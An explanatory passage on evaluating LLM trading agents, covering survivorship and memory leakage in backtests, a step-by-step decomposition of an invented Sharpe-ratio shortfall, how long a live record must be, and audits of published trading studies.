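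The choice of shares in a backtest can produce a large return before any agent makes a decision. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* used 56 companies that are large today. Holding all 56 in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for an S&P 500 index fund.

#### Market conditions

The same benchmark ran six models through a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. It split each return into a part the agent could have earned by holding the market and following common investment styles, and a remainder called alpha. In the median of 91 runs, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the combined size of these parts. No run had a significant alpha.

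In 2022 the fund lost 18.6%. All six models lost less on average in the runs that hid names and dates, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2026 the fund gained 12.1%, and no model averaged more than 8.1%. An agent can therefore look better or worse from one period to the next without any change in its ability to pick shares.

When asked without any data how shares moved over 20-day windows in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. Yet the runs for that year produced no significant alpha with either hidden or real names. Memory may still have helped a little, since only a very large alpha could be reliably detected from a single run.

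### Splitting a shortfall into steps

A tester who controls the backtest can correct its faults and rerun it. In an invented example, an agent has a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 in a backtest covering 2021–2025 and 0.4 in its first live year. The tester corrects one fault at a time, keeping the earlier corrections.

| Step (invented figures) | Sharpe ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original backtest | 2.0 | |
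| Charge fees and use realistic trading prices | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Use each past date's list of companies, including later failures | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Show headlines only after their publication time | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Replace the best of 20 prompts with the average of all 20 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Suppress the model's memory of outcomes | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Live year | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Leakage from headlines and memory accounts for 0.5 of the total fall of 1.6, or a little under a third. The last 0.2 comes from market conditions, remaining differences in how orders are filled, and chance.

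The memory step is the least certain because no available method removes only memory, so the true effect could be smaller or larger than 0.3. The prompt step can also remove too much. If the chosen prompt really was better than the others, the average of all 20 understates what the agent can do.

The order of the corrections also affects how much of the drop is attributed to each. Suppose the tester suppresses memory second and changes the company list near the end. Memory is strongest for the famous survivors on the original list, so suppressing it before changing the list might lower the ratio by 0.5, leaving only 0.1 for the list change. The total is still 0.6, and averaging over the two orders attributes 0.4 to memory and 0.2 to survivorship, as a Shapley value would if these were the only two faults.

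Zhang, Li and colleagues added each fault separately to a correct backtest in *When Alpha Disappears*, so the order of the faults could not affect the results. This isolates the effect of each fault, but those effects may not add up to the effect of all the faults together.

### How long a live record has to be

The t-statistic of an average return is the average divided by its standard error. Over T years, the standard error of the annual average is the annual standard deviation divided by √T. For returns above the risk-free rate, this gives

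t = Sharpe ratio × √T

A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2 on average, and bad luck will still leave it below 2 about half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result requires nearly eight years. If the true ratio is 0.5, reaching an average t-statistic of 2 takes sixteen years.

Measuring returns daily instead of monthly does not shorten the record needed. It gives more observations, but each has a smaller average return relative to its variability, and the two effects cancel. The formula assumes that returns are roughly normal and independent. A strategy that earns small premiums and occasionally suffers a large loss needs a longer record, because the large loss may not have happened yet.

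Over six months, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 24% chance of earning less than the risk-free rate, and a strategy with a true ratio of zero has the same chance of showing a ratio above 1. In LiveTradeBench, the best Sharpe ratio on shares was 2.64 over 50 trading days, which is not significantly above zero because the standard error is about 2.2. *PortBench* (2026) ran its real-time test for 12 trading days in July 2026, and a Sharpe ratio over that period would have a standard error of about 4.6.

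By the same arithmetic, five years of backtesting in the invented example give a standard error of about 0.45 and one live year gives 1.0, so the fall of 1.6 has a standard error of about 1.1. The live year alone does not prove that the original backtest was inflated. The reruns are better evidence because they use the same days and change only the faults.

Testing more accounts helps less than it would if their results were independent. In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the agents bought the same token within one hour, so their results were far from independent. Repeating runs of the same model averages out its random choices, but every run still depends on the same market. Those random choices do matter, since *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* found that two runs of one model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average.

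Scoring individual decisions gives more information than measuring the annual alpha of a single run. Across 9,101 purchases and sales in that benchmark, the agents' choices earned an average of 0.10% less than the market over five days, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. The interval accounts for dependence between decisions by grouping those made on the same day. The annual alpha of a single run typically had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points.

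### What published studies report

Survivorship bias came up in only 1.2% of the 164 conference papers that Kong and colleagues reviewed, far less often than look-ahead bias. They also surveyed researchers and practitioners. Of the 50 who answered every required question, 74% described ready-made tools for checking such biases as scarce or non-existent.

Xia and colleagues report much higher figures. Of the 80 trading systems they reviewed, 50 split their data in time order, 48 control for survivorship, and 47 include explicit trading costs. The two reviews do not necessarily conflict, because Kong and colleagues counted papers on LLMs in finance generally, many of which do not test a trading strategy, whereas Xia and colleagues counted only trading systems. Splitting data in time order does not prevent memory effects, because the model's original training text may cover both sides of the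 split.

*Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers, of which 75 contained a trading test. Half of those tests deducted no costs, and only seven papers estimated costs from market data. The median test period was 12 months, too short to establish a Sharpe ratio of 1. Six papers evaluated their system live.

Of the 75 papers in Zhang's audit, 21 (28%) tested after the model's cutoff, tested live, or used a point-in-time model. Among the 51 papers whose test was not known to come after the cutoff, 98% had none of these controls, but the way Zhang formed this group already excludes most papers that had one. Only five papers combined such a control with trading costs and a count of trials. Some of the reported counts are also less useful than they appear, because 13 of 23 gave the number of repeated runs of the same strategy rather than the number of strategies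 tried.

LLMs coded the papers, although a script checked every supporting quotation and a second LLM pass agreed on the leakage code for 89% of a sample of 18. Zhang also sells research tools in this field. The audit proposes that every study report six things:

- the dates of the test and the number of assets
- the model, its training cutoff, and whether the test came later
- the trading costs, and the level of costs at which the profit disappears
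- the number of strategies, prompts or settings tried
- a performance statistic corrected for that number
- a comparison with a benchmark or a similar portfolio

The list does not cover web search, revised data or stored notes, so a study could report all six items and still have leakage through any of them.
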